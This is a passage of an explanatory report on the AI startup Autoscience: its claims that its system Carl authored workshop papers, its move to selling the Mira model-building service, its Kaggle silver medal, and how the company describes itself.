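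Autoscience may well be right that its AI system, Carl, was the first to get papers through workshop review with some human help. The broader claim, that Carl was the first AI to do so by itself, is weaker than Sakana's. The NeurIPS 2026 workshop credits Sakana with the first fully AI-generated manuscript to pass review at an ICLR workshop. Being first at a workshop soon mattered somewhat less. Scientific American reports that another company, Intology, said its system Zochi had passed review for the main proceedings of a leading language-technology conference in 2025, with people checking the results and corresponding with reviewers.

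### From papers to customers

Autoscience plans to earn its income from the managed service it offers large companies. Its first markets are finance, manufacturing and fraud detection, where a small improvement can be worth a lot. For example, if a bank lost $50 million a year to fraud, a model that cut those losses by 2% would save it $1 million a year.

R&D World treated the launch of Mira as a bigger strategic development than the prizes and papers. Carl produced papers that anyone can read, while Mira produces better models that the customer keeps. Autoscience promises to help organisations develop "proprietary machine learning breakthroughs", and a customer that pays for a competitive edge has little reason to let the supplier publish it. If Mira succeeds, outsiders are likely to see less of the company's best research.

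The change also affects the system's rules. Cowan told Undark that Carl's built-in standards included a ban on using human subjects or sensitive data. A fraud-detection model usually learns from customers' transactions, which are sensitive. Autoscience must therefore have different rules for such work or need them soon, but its funding announcement does not describe any.

The company's main public evidence for a potential customer is its system's silver medal in Santa 2025, a contest on Kaggle, a website where teams compete for the best score on a shared problem. About 3,300 teams took part. In a contest of that size, Kaggle gives silver to roughly the top 5%, below a small group of gold medallists, so the system finished in about the top 165. Cowan called the medal "a very serious proof point that this stuff works," and Autoscience says its system was the first fully autonomous one to place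 in a live, featured Kaggle competition.

The medal is better evidence of ability than the workshop papers, because a score depends less on reviewers' taste and most of the competitors were presumably trying hard to win. Autoscience calls Santa 2025 a machine-learning competition, but the task was a puzzle about packing up to 200 Christmas-tree shapes into the smallest possible squares. A computer can score each packing exactly, and that score won't change later, which suits Autoscience's method of keeping the best of 100 attempts. The method suits fraud detection less well, because a fraud model has to work on future transactions.

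Medal-winning entries with AI-written code are also becoming less remarkable. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Lukyanenko describes finishing 93rd of more than 6,000 teams in a contest about the geology of wells. AI agents wrote essentially all of his code, but he chose what to try next. If Autoscience's system worked without such direction, that independence is the impressive part of its result. The company doesn't explain in its announcement who set up the system for the contest or whether anyone intervened during it. Those details matter because the company also presented Carl's papers as autonomous work, though they involved several kinds of human help.

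### What to call the company

Autoscience has changed how it describes itself since it introduced Carl. It appeared in March 2025 as Autoscience Institute, and by March 2026 it called itself "an applied research lab". Reporters have mostly used business terms. Buntz called it a startup in April 2025, and R&D World and SiliconANGLE (2026) did the same when Autoscience announced its funding. Undark called it a "tech company".

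Autoscience is a startup, and "applied research lab" describes its work better than "institute" does. The company is young and small, and it depends on investors while it looks for customers. It develops new methods to use in particular products, though it has released little research by which to judge the lab. Its systems do research, but the "Institute" in its name may lead readers to assume it is a nonprofit that publishes most of its work.

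The company seems to be using "Institute" less. It calls itself just "Autoscience" in its funding announcement, and its trademark application is for that word alone.
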